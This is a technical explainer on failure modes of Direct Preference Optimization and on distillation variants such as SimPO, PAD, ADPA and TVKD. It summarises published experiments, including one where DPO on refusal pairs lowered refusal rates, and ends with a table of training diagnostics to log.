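A DPO run normally logs the loss, the average margin and the reward accuracy. All three depend only on the difference between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, so they can keep improving while the student's own responses get worse. To notice this, a trainer has to record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately and read the student's current responses.

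### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, training moved the chosen response's log-probability from −120 to −125 and the rejected one's from −100 to −115. With β = 0.1, the margin rose to 1 and the loss fell from 0.69 to 0.31. The chosen response became about 150 times less likely, and the margin grew only because the rejected response became about 3.3 million times less likely.

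*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines displacement over a whole dataset. It has happened if both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell during training. Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses must have gained probability. The displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A response with a log-probability of −120 has almost no probability to lose, so its own fall hardly matters. The concern is that the same updates also affect many similar responses.

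To find out which answers gain the probability that the preferred answer loses, the researchers used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and can be answered in one token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

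| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |

The displacement was benign in the last row, where the two answers had opposite meanings, and catastrophic in the others, where they had similar meanings.

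The reason is how a model turns its hidden representation into token probabilities. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden representation. A DPO step moves the hidden representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In a toy example, each vector is a single number for how negative the word is, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the representation by 1 − 2 = −1. The scores then change by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". This reduces the loss because the score of "No" rises relative to "Never", but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

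For longer responses, the hidden representations of the two responses matter as well. Let H_w be the sum of the representations at every position in the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues' similarity score, CHES, is

⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, which should make displacement worse. The researchers tested this by training three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed from group to group. The higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell, and in the groups with low scores it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

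Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, and labeled refusals as preferred over answers that complied. Because the models already refused most of the prompts, both responses were refusals in over 70% of pairs. DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to make them refuse. A teacher choosing between two refusals produces the same kind of pair.

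One remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the log-probability of the chosen response:

L_DPO − λ log π_θ(y_w|x)

This prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. But this filter discards nearly all the data, and the refusal rate fell again when the researchers kept more than 15% of the pairs. Computing the score requires only the student, so a trainer could score each pair with either response as the preferred one before paying for the teacher's label.

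*More is Less* found that pairs of the student's own responses gave the best protection against jailbreaks. The pairs in this experiment also came from the student, so using the student's own responses is not enough unless the two responses also differ in the behaviour that training is meant to change. In general chat, where DPO usually improves students, Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign.

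### Responses outside the data

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, offer a different explanation, based on the KL penalty. If t is the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the KL divergence is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × t log t over all possible responses. They prove that DPO's loss stays the same if it is derived with a sum over only the responses in the dataset, which lets the student change the probability of any other response without a penalty. Minimizing the DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the student stays close to the reference model on those other responses.

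The weaker objective also favours displacement. The function t log t is 0 when t = 1, but it reaches its lowest value, about −0.37, when t = 1/e ≈ 0.37. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as both responses in the pair, the student can lower the penalty by moving probability to it, without losing reward. The best policy under the weaker objective then makes both responses in the pair at most 37% as likely as they were under the reference model. Such an outside response almost always exists, because a pair contains only two of the many possible answers. The proof doesn't show that training will reach this policy, since the same loss also fits the full RLHF objective.

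Pipano and colleagues' remedy, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. The implicit reward becomes

(β/t) log t

When a response becomes ten times less likely than under the reference model, its effective β is ten times larger. In a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch of DPO continued to become less likely in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, 4.21% did. Chosen responses still became less likely on average, but by much less than with DPO. The researchers proved that a minimum at t = 1 or above is necessary to rule out this kind of displacement, but did not prove that it is sufficient.

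### Margins without a limit

With one hard label per pair, the margin can grow without limit because a larger margin always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.007 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at 10. With β = 0.1, a margin of 10 means that the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of about 10⁴³.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the student can adjust the probability of each response separately. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every rejected response approaches zero, as long as every chosen response stays above zero. The student can meet this condition while giving almost all its probability to responses that are not in the data. β affects the speed of training but not its end point.

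DPO can make the chosen response less likely, as a simple model that ignores word order shows. Suppose the chosen response is "a clear and helpful answer" and the rejected one is "a clear and rude answer". Only "helpful" and "rude" distinguish them, so training raises the probability of "helpful" at every position. The response that gains most is "helpful helpful helpful helpful helpful", and the chosen response loses probability to it. Real language models do use word order, but the example shows how a small difference between two responses can dominate what a model learns.

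Stopping early limits the damage, but some pairs may need more training than others. Fisch and colleagues instead give each pair a target. They train an explicit reward model on the preference data, score both responses once, and then train the student with the loss

( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) − m )²

where m is the student's margin for y_1 over y_2. They call this reward distillation. If the reward model puts y_1 ahead by 1, the loss is 1 at a margin of 0, falls to 0 at a margin of 1, and rises to 4 at a margin of 3. Training therefore pulls a margin back when it overshoots. With enough data to cover all possible responses, the student that minimizes this loss is also the best policy for the RLHF objective.

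Likelihood displacement can still occur with a finite target. In the worked pair, log-probabilities of −125 and −115 give a margin of exactly 1. If the reward model's difference is also 1, the distillation loss is zero, although the chosen response has become 150 times less likely. Fisch and colleagues have a second version that should counter displacement by adding a penalty on D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). This reverses the order used in RLHF, so the average is over the reference model's responses, and the penalty grows when the student stops producing responses the reference model often produces.

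The researchers tested these losses on summarization, with an explicit reward model as the ground truth. They selected the training pairs to vary how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80%. When it won in half the pairs or fewer, every version with reward distillation beat both DPO and IPO, a relative of DPO that gives every pair the same target margin. A version with five reward models usually did best in those cases, but the researchers had built it for the bias they were testing by training its reward models on subsets with different length preferences. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model gave no improvement.

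On Anthropic's helpfulness data, without an added bias, reward distillation had only a small advantage over DPO. Reward distillation with one reward model won 65.6% of comparisons with the model before preference training, and DPO won 64.2%. When the two were compared directly, each won 48.2% of the time. Reward distillation therefore seems worth the extra step mainly when the labels have a bias that the reward model can correct or avoid. A reward model with the same bias would give the student biased targets.

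### Moving too far from the reference model

Raheja and Pochhi describe over-optimization, a common pattern in preference training. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the reward it is optimizing keeps rising, but the true quality of its responses peaks and then falls. In DPO, the margin is the quantity that keeps rising.

Pipano and colleagues observed the fall when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 to compare 512 summaries from each trained model with summaries from the model before training.

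| Epochs | DPO win rate (%) | SquaredPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

DPO improved the model very little in the first epoch and then made it much worse. Llama 3 may already have written better summaries than the dataset's, which would leave it little to learn. Zephyr, by contrast, improved over three epochs even though it ranked nearly all its training pairs correctly after one, so no fixed number of epochs is safe for every run. Zephyr's β was 0.1 and this experiment's was 0.01, so the student's log-probabilities here had to move ten times as far to reach the same margin.

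SquaredPO avoided the decline, but its win rates are about what an unchanged model would get. When the log-probability of a rejected response falls by 6, DPO with β = 0.01 adds 0.06 to the margin, while SquaredPO adds 0.01 × e⁶ × 6 ≈ 24, which leaves the pair with practically no weight. SquaredPO may therefore have been robust partly because it soon stopped training on most pairs. The researchers had not tuned β for SquaredPO, and a better value might have produced a real improvement.

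In offline DPO, a student can start repeating itself or inventing facts without any change in the loss, as long as its log-probabilities for the stored responses stay the same. In RLHF, new behavior like this immediately increases the KL penalty, because RLHF computes that penalty on new responses.

Raheja and Pochhi describe a hybrid method, HyPO, that restores this safeguard. It uses stored pairs for the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on fresh responses from the student:

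L_DPO + λ D_KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

In distillation, the fresh responses have the advantage of needing no labels from the teacher. But sampling them slows training, and the reference model has to stay available to score them. The penalty measures only distance, so it applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones. An option that needs less compute is to save several checkpoints, have the student answer the same held-out prompts at each one, and keep the checkpoint with the best answers.

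### Responses that grow longer

Increasing length is often the easiest sign of over-optimization to spot. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two sets of human preferences, one over Anthropic's conversations and one over Reddit summaries. Chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything it had trained on.

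The formula for two sources predicts this amplification. It also implies that students trained with smaller values of β will write longer answers, and they did.

Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts α points of reward for every token. Repeating the derivation of DPO with the reward r(x, y) − α|y| gives the loss

−log σ( m + α|y_w| − α|y_l| )

With α = 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5 if its chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Training therefore concentrates on pairs whose chosen response is shorter.

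At the same β, adding the length term made answers much shorter without significantly changing how often GPT-4 preferred them to the chosen responses in the data. Among models whose answers were equally long, a small β with the length term gave win rates close to 20% higher for conversations, and close to 15% higher for summaries, than β = 0.5 without it. A trainer can therefore let the student learn more from the preferences without making its answers longer. But length was only weakly related to the KL divergence, so normal-length answers don't rule out other kinds of over-optimization.

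The length term doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where average response length was 1,896 with DPO alone and 1,895 with the extra term. The length-controlled win rates were 25.1% and 25.0%. DPO had not lengthened the responses, which averaged 1,972 before training. Length growth depends on the preference pairs, so it makes sense to compare the lengths of chosen and rejected responses before adding a correction.

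### A student that cannot represent the reward

All the failures so far could, in principle, come from too little data or too much training. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also fail because the student is too limited to represent the true reward, even with unlimited data, correct Bradley-Terry labels and perfect optimization.

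Their example has one prompt and three responses, called P, Q and R here, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The student has a single adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference model is the student at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely. The student can only make P more likely by making Q less likely, and vice versa.

With β = 1, the student's margin is θ for P over R, −2θ for Q over P, and −θ for Q over R. The true reward differences are 1, 1 and 2, so the three comparisons fit best at θ = 1, −0.5 and −2 respectively. No single value fits all three, so the result depends on how often each comparison appears in the data.

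| | Reward | Before training | DPO, almost only P–R pairs | DPO, equal numbers of each pair | RLHF with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | | 0 | 1 | −0.43 | −1.00 |
| Probability of P | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.205 | 0.091 |
| Probability of Q | 3 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.481 | 0.664 |
| Probability of R | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.314 | 0.245 |
| Average reward | | 2.000 | 1.845 | 2.167 | 2.419 |

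When almost all the pairs compare P with R, DPO makes the best response the least likely, and the average reward is lower than before training. The RLHF policy in the last column has the same limitation, but it puts Q first because it optimizes the average reward directly. If P–Q and Q–R pairs are equally common, DPO favours P over Q once P–R pairs are more than about 3.6 times as common as either.

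Overall reward accuracy would hide this failure when P–R pairs dominate, because the student ranks every P–R pair correctly and both other kinds of pair wrongly. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind would reveal it. In a real dataset, one might group pairs by subject area or by which models wrote the two responses.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds a free parameter to the reward of each response in the dataset. These parameters can account for the part of the true reward that the student can't represent. A penalty restricts them to reward changes that wouldn't alter the best RLHF policy when β is large. In the example, AuxDPO arrives at θ = −0.5, which puts Q first, regardless of how common each comparison is, as long as all three appear.

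After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.3% on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions from many subjects. It scored 27.1% after training with DPO and 25.4% before training. The gain is large, but it doesn't confirm the explanation, because nobody measured how far the true reward was from what the model could represent. A model with 8 billion parameters is also far more flexible than one with a single parameter. The example is most relevant to small students and to datasets in which one kind of comparison is much more common than the rest.

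### A reference model that favours the rejected response

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the best RLHF policy assigns every chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, they calculate that 45.5% of the pairs in their dataset violate this condition.

Much of that figure probably has little to do with quality. The gap between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses had a standard deviation of about 47, and much of that variation probably comes from differences in length. Comparing per-token averages would be fairer.

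Yang and colleagues also accept that a policy favouring some rejected responses can still be the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. They use hard labels to prove that DPO has a different optimum in such cases, but hard labels leave the margin unbounded on every pair, including those that meet the condition. When labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. The difference in the proof therefore comes from unbounded margins, not from the reference model's ranking.

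A poor reference model can still make DPO ineffective in practice, because a pair loses most of its weight before the student closes a large gap. With β = 0.1, closing a gap of 47 requires a margin of 4.7, and the pair's weight at that margin is only 0.009.

Yang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the reference model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data to make it worse, then running DPO on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their method, CPO, reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% from the same starting points. CPO subtracts an extra amount from the margin inside the loss, so each pair keeps its influence for longer. This suggests that CPO recovers better from a bad start. The results don't show how much of DPO's weakness came from the way the reference ranked pairs, because the fine-tuning had also taught the student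 to write bad responses.

The formula for CPO's extra amount is

γ ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) )

Taken literally, this can't work for long responses. A log-probability of −120 makes 1/π_ref about 10⁵², so a working version has to rescale the probabilities, for instance by averaging over tokens. The gain was also much smaller with an ordinary reference model. CPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO, and its Arena-Hard win rate was 32.6%, compared with 28.9%.

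Requiring every chosen response to be more likely than the rejected one also conflicts with the purpose of the KL penalty. If the student assigns very low probability to nearly all the chosen responses, an SFT warm start on similar responses is a simpler solution.

### What to log

The table lists measurements that help distinguish these failures. The first five use the stored pairs and take little extra compute. The rest require new responses from the student to held-out prompts, which a trainer can generate at each saved checkpoint.

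| What to log | Warning sign | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before the first update | Clearly different from 0.693 | The reference model is not the model the student started from, or the stored log-probabilities are wrong | Check the model, chat format and length limit, unless the difference is deliberate |
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, separately | Both fall while the margin grows | Likelihood displacement, which may be benign | Read new responses; remove pairs that are too similar or add an SFT term |
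| Margins on training and held-out pairs | Training margins keep growing while held-out margins level off or fall | Overfitting to hard labels | Stop earlier, or give each pair a target margin |
| Reward accuracy for each kind of pair | High overall but below 50% for a rare kind | One kind of comparison dominates, possibly with a student too limited to fit them all | Balance the pairs or use a larger student |
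| Average log-probability per token of chosen responses | Very low before training and hardly higher afterwards | The responses are too unfamiliar to the student | More SFT, or pairs closer to what the student writes |
| KL divergence on new responses | Rises while a judge's ratings fall | Over-optimization | Return to an earlier checkpoint, raise β or add a KL penalty on new responses |
| Length of new responses | Longer than nearly all responses in the data | The student has exaggerated a length preference | Balance lengths within pairs or add a length term |
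| Rate of the behaviour that training should encourage, such as refusing unsafe requests | Falls although reward accuracy rises | Catastrophic displacement | Use pairs in which only the chosen response shows the behaviour |

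## Comparing DPO with methods that use more of the teacher's information

A preference pair records only which of two responses the teacher preferred. Newer methods give the student more information, such as a ranking of several responses, the strength of each preference, or a score for every likely next token. Each outperformed DPO overall in its developers' experiments. But those experiments often also changed the responses or the amount of tuning, and these changes can matter more than the extra information.

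| Method | What the student receives | What the trainer needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and SimPO | The better response in each pair | Answers in text |
| PRO | A ranking of several responses | Answers in text |
| PAD | A probability for every possible ranking | Token probabilities, for the student's responses and for the letters in a multiple-choice question |
| ADPA | A score for every likely next token | Weights that the trainer can fine-tune, and the same vocabulary as the student's |
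| TVKD | One number per response, besides the preference label | The raw token scores (logits) of a teacher trained with DPO |

### SimPO

SimPO changes the reward and leaves the labels alone, so it needs no more from the teacher than DPO does. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed the loss

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

The reward is β times the average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. The constant γ is a target margin. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the value inside σ is positive only if the chosen response's average log-probability is more than 0.5 higher than the rejected one's.

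In the earlier example, the chosen response had 150 tokens and the rejected one had 80, and the student's average log-probabilities per token were −0.79 and −1.30. The SimPO margin is then 1.03. Subtracting γ leaves 0.03, which gives the pair a weight of 0.49, compared with 0.26 without γ. The target margin keeps pairs influential for longer, but it doesn't stop the margin from growing past the target.

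Meng and colleagues designed SimPO so that the reward would match what the model is likely to write. After DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs. Without averaging over length, the trained models wrote longer and worse responses. SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the student near its starting point, so the method relies on a low learning rate and varied data to keep it there.

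SimPO achieved clearly higher length-controlled win rates than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. A Mistral 7B model trained with the Zephyr recipe scored 8.4% after SFT, 15.1% after DPO and 21.5% after SimPO. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the figures were 26.0%, 40.3% and 44.7%. On MT-Bench, however, GPT-4 gave DPO and SimPO the same score for both Mistral models tested.

SimPO's lead has been inconsistent. It was only 1.2 to 1.3 points in Gu and colleagues' experiments, and in Li's 2026 comparison SimPO was far behind DPO on a small student and slightly ahead on a larger one. Meng and colleagues themselves found tuning crucial for every method they tried, including DPO.

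### From rankings to a distribution over rankings

If the teacher scores four responses, DPO normally uses only the best and the worst, while preference ranking optimization (PRO) uses the whole order. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, so a ranking can carry up to 4.6 bits, compared with one bit for a pair.

Ranking losses build on the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. Write r(y) for the student's average log-probability per token and y_(1) to y_(n) for the responses from best to worst. A ranking loss is then

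−Σ_i log [ exp(β r(y_(i))) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(β r(y_(j))) ]

Gu and colleagues use this loss in the simpler version of their method, preference-aligned distillation (PAD). The formula in their paper lacks the minus sign, so minimizing it would make the teacher's ranking less likely.

A ranking still hides how close the responses were. Suppose the teacher's scores, after multiplying by β, are 2 for A, 1.9 for B and 0 for C. The ranking loss treats A, B, C as the only correct order. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the teacher gives that order a probability of 43%, and B, A, C a probability of 39%. The full version of PAD trains the student to match these probabilities for every order. Its loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

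½ D_KL( P ‖ M ) + ½ D_KL( S ‖ M )

where P is the teacher's distribution over rankings, S is the student's, and M is the average of the two.

The teacher's score for a response mixes two quantities:

(1 − α) r_teacher(y) + α log p_sel(y)

Here r_teacher is the teacher's average log-probability per token, and p_sel is the probability the teacher gives the response in a multiple-choice question. Gu and colleagues set α to 0.8. At α = 1, the trainer needs only the probabilities of the answer letters. Each response gets one score, so the student and teacher can use different tokenizers.

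Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways and eight in 40,320, so the researchers split larger sets into groups of four and train on one group per round. For twelve responses, this cut training from 52.7 to 42.1 GPU hours, and the win rate was about a point higher.

### The PAD experiments

The main experiments used prompts from UltraFeedback and two teacher–student pairs: Gemma 2 9B with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student, and Llama 3.1 8B with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. All the models had already learned to follow instructions. Each student generated four responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8, and training lasted one epoch.

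The DPO, SimPO and PRO baselines also used responses sampled from the student. They ranked these responses by the teacher's multiple-choice probabilities, and DPO and SimPO trained on the best response paired with the worst. In preliminary tests, splitting each ranking into several pairs didn't improve DPO or SimPO much.

The study also tested three ways of imitating the teacher: token-level distillation on the dataset's responses, SeqKD, and MiniLLM (a form of on-policy distillation). The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

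| Training | Gemma, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Gemma, Arena-Hard (%) | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Llama, Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student) | 39.51 | 37.55 | 27.82 | 31.70 |
| Token-level distillation | 41.67 | 52.36 | 29.11 | 41.68 |
| SeqKD | 42.91 | 54.87 | 29.48 | 42.52 |
| MiniLLM | 42.97 | 55.75 | 30.05 | 42.21 |
| DPO | 43.77 | 57.43 | 31.42 | 44.71 |
| SimPO | 44.94 | 58.64 | 32.74 | 44.85 |
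| PRO | 45.87 | 58.95 | 32.11 | 45.09 |
| PAD, one ranking | 46.13 | 59.07 | 32.71 | 45.23 |
| PAD, all rankings | 49.62 | 60.00 | 33.61 | 46.73 |
| None (teacher) | 55.27 | 61.16 | 37.01 | 52.66 |

PAD produced the best student in every column. It also led on school mathematics, where the Gemma student solved 59.3% of GSM8K problems when trained with PAD and 57.1% when trained with DPO.

Two claims in the PAD abstract need qualifying. The improvement of "over 20%" is relative to the untrained student. The Gemma student's gain over DPO was 13% on AlpacaEval 2 and 4% on Arena-Hard. The second claim is that the Gemma student surpassed its teacher on MT-Bench, but it scored 7.02 to the teacher's 6.99 on a test with only 80 questions.

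### Where PAD's lead comes from

PAD beat DPO by 5.85 points with the Gemma student on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing DPO with SimPO accounted for 1.17 of those points, using whole rankings added 0.93, and the simpler version of PAD added 0.26. The remaining 3.49 came from replacing one ranking with a distribution over all rankings. With the Llama student, that last step gained only 0.90.

The last step comes closest to testing graded preferences, because the responses and the teacher's scores stay the same. The test is imperfect because the loss also changes from a log-likelihood to a Jensen-Shannon divergence.

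Most of the useful information seems to come from the multiple-choice question. Without it, PAD reached only 41.59%, below the 43.77% of DPO, which had better labels because its pairs came from the multiple-choice probabilities.

PAD's settings also make the teacher's preferences much less gradual. It used β = 10 and α = 0.8, which raises p_sel to the power 10 × 0.8 = 8 in the distribution. If the teacher gives two responses probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25, this step increases the odds between them from 2.2:1 to about 549:1, ignoring the small contribution of r_teacher. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.28, the odds after this step are only 1.7:1. PAD therefore treats most clear preferences almost as hard labels and differs from a ranking loss mainly on near-ties.

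Gu and colleagues did not include a natural control, DPO with soft labels, like the loss that the Ministral developers used for online DPO. If p were computed from the same multiple-choice probabilities, this control would show whether PAD needs rankings at all.

DPO may also have been less well tuned than PAD. The researchers report searching over five values of β for PAD and choosing the highest, 10. They report no search over β for DPO and don't give the value they used. They also searched over learning rates, but they report one rate for each model family, not one for each method.

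Some of the differences between methods may also be due to chance, because the tables give a single result for each method. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions. If each were an independent win or loss, a win rate near 45% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, before counting differences between training runs. The gaps of about one point between neighbouring methods are therefore too small to interpret. PAD's lead over DPO is more convincing because it appeared with every combination of teacher and student.

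| Teacher and student | Before training (%) | DPO (%) | PAD (%) | PAD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, Gemma 2B | 39.51 | 43.77 | 49.62 | 5.85 |
| Gemma 27B, Gemma 2B | 39.51 | 51.93 | 55.96 | 4.03 |
| Llama 8B, Llama 3B | 27.82 | 31.42 | 33.61 | 2.19 |
| Gemma 9B, Llama 3B | 27.82 | 49.42 | 51.96 | 2.54 |
| Gemma 9B, Qwen 1.5B | 9.37 | 16.66 | 20.57 | 3.91 |

A consistent lead makes chance unlikely, but a badly tuned baseline would also produce one.

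The choice of teacher mattered much more than the choice of method. The Llama student's score differed by 18 points between the Llama and Gemma teachers, as described earlier, while PAD added 2 to 3 points to DPO. The Gemma student also did better with DPO and the 27-billion-parameter teacher than with PAD and the 9-billion-parameter one. Someone who can get only text from a very good teacher may therefore do better using DPO with that teacher than using a more informative method with a weaker open one.

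### ADPA: scores for individual tokens

DPO gives one label to two whole responses, which may contain hundreds of tokens each. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, instead give the student feedback on every token. Their method, ADPA, starts by training the teacher itself with DPO on a preference dataset. The student then writes a response ŷ to each prompt. At every position t, the trainer compares the teacher's probabilities after and before DPO:

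A_t(a) = log( π_after(a | x, ŷ_<t) / π_before(a | x, ŷ_<t) )

This is the advantage of token a, leaving out a constant factor. If DPO raised the teacher's probability for a token from 0.1 to 0.2, its advantage is 0.69. If DPO lowered it from 0.1 to 0.05, the advantage is −0.69. The loss is

L_SFT − λ Σ_t Σ_a π_θ(a | x, ŷ_<t) A_t(a)

L_SFT is the SFT loss on the dataset's chosen response, and λ sets the weight of the advantages. The sum over a means that the student learns about both the tokens it wrote and those it didn't. In practice, the trainer stores advantages for only about 50 tokens per position.

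The advantage term has no built-in limit. The student maximizes it by putting all its probability on the token with the highest advantage, even if the teacher gives that token a low probability. The SFT term and the length of training have to prevent this. In one experiment, a reward model's ratings of the student rose with λ up to 3 and then fell.

The teacher plays a different role here than in Zephyr or PAD. The labels come from the dataset, and the teacher learns from them first. The student therefore learns from the larger model's interpretation of those labels rather than from new judgements.

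Gao and colleagues tested four students on two datasets. The table shows the results for HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses rated for helpfulness. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against the ADPA-trained version of the same student, so ADPA scores 50% by definition.

| Student | AlpacaEval, before (%) | AlpacaEval, DPO (%) | MT-Bench, before | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, ADPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
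| Danube3 500M | 38.0 | 36.1 | 2.54 | 2.52 | 2.70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.8 | 39.3 | 3.29 | 3.38 | 3.62 |
| Danube2 1.8B | 39.5 | 40.3 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 4.04 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.0 | 38.6 | 4.26 | 4.51 | 4.40 |

GPT-4 preferred ADPA's responses to DPO's for every student. On MT-Bench, though, DPO did better than ADPA with the largest student.

The smallest student scored slightly lower after DPO on HelpSteer2 than before it, by 1.9 points on AlpacaEval and 0.02 on MT-Bench. These drops are thin evidence of real harm, although Gao and colleagues present such results as a loss that alignment causes in small models. On the other dataset, DPO-MIX-7K, the same student's AlpacaEval score rose from 34.4% to 35.1%. SFT on HelpSteer2's chosen responses lowered its AlpacaEval score more than DPO did, to 32.4%, so the data may have suited the model badly. The safer conclusion is that DPO did not help this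 student.

DPO and ADPA also trained on different text. DPO used the dataset's pairs, while ADPA added responses the student had written. Using Danube2 and DPO-MIX-7K, Gao and colleagues tested how much this difference mattered by changing the text on which they computed the advantages.

| Training | Win rate against standard ADPA (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 31.4 |
| ADPA on the dataset's chosen responses | 30.6 |
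| ADPA on responses from the teacher | 30.5 |
| ADPA on the dataset's rejected responses | 49.1 |
| ADPA on the student's own responses (standard) | 50.0 |

Token-level advantages did no better than DPO when applied to the dataset's chosen responses. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between these responses and what the student writes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the dataset's rejected responses worked almost as well as the student's own. It is unclear what makes a text suitable, but the advantages alone don't account for ADPA's lead. DPO on pairs of the student's own responses would have been a fairer comparison.

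The comparison between the teacher's two versions seems important. Students trained on the DPO-trained teacher's probabilities alone, without the earlier version, won only 32% to 46% of comparisons with full ADPA, depending on the student.

It is again unclear how well the DPO baseline was tuned. Gao and colleagues tried six weights for the advantage term but report no search for DPO. The DPO-MIX-7K dataset also has only about 7,000 pairs, which gives about 55 updates per epoch at a batch size of 128, so a DPO run with a low learning rate might barely change the student.

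### TVKD: an offset for each pair

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the DPO loss and add a correction from a DPO-trained teacher. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward that one can expect from there on. Their method, TVKD, computes a value for each partly written response s from the teacher's logits Q(s, a):

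V(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a)/β )

Each token then earns the change in value that it causes. This is a form of reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to make learning easier. Adding up the changes over a response of three tokens gives

(V_1 − V_0) + (V_2 − V_1) + (V_3 − V_2) = V_3 − V_0

The values in the middle cancel. V_0 depends only on the prompt, so it also cancels when the loss compares two responses. With m as the DPO margin, the whole loss reduces to

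−log σ( m − α ( V(x, y_w) − V(x, y_l) ) )

The teacher therefore contributes a single offset per pair. With α = 0.7, a pair starts with a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.5 if the chosen response's value is 1 higher than the rejected response's, and 0.33 if it is 1 lower. TVKD changes how much each pair counts, but within a pair every token gets the same weight, as in DPO. Kwon and colleagues illustrate the method with the values of individual words in an answer about photosynthesis, which can give the impression that the student learns from each word separately.

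TVKD's correction can also change the best policy, although the TVKD paper argues that it does not, relying on a classic theorem about reward shaping. That conclusion requires all finished responses to have the same value, in which case the offset would be zero and TVKD would be identical to DPO. TVKD can have an effect only when the final values differ, and then the best policy shifts towards responses with high values.

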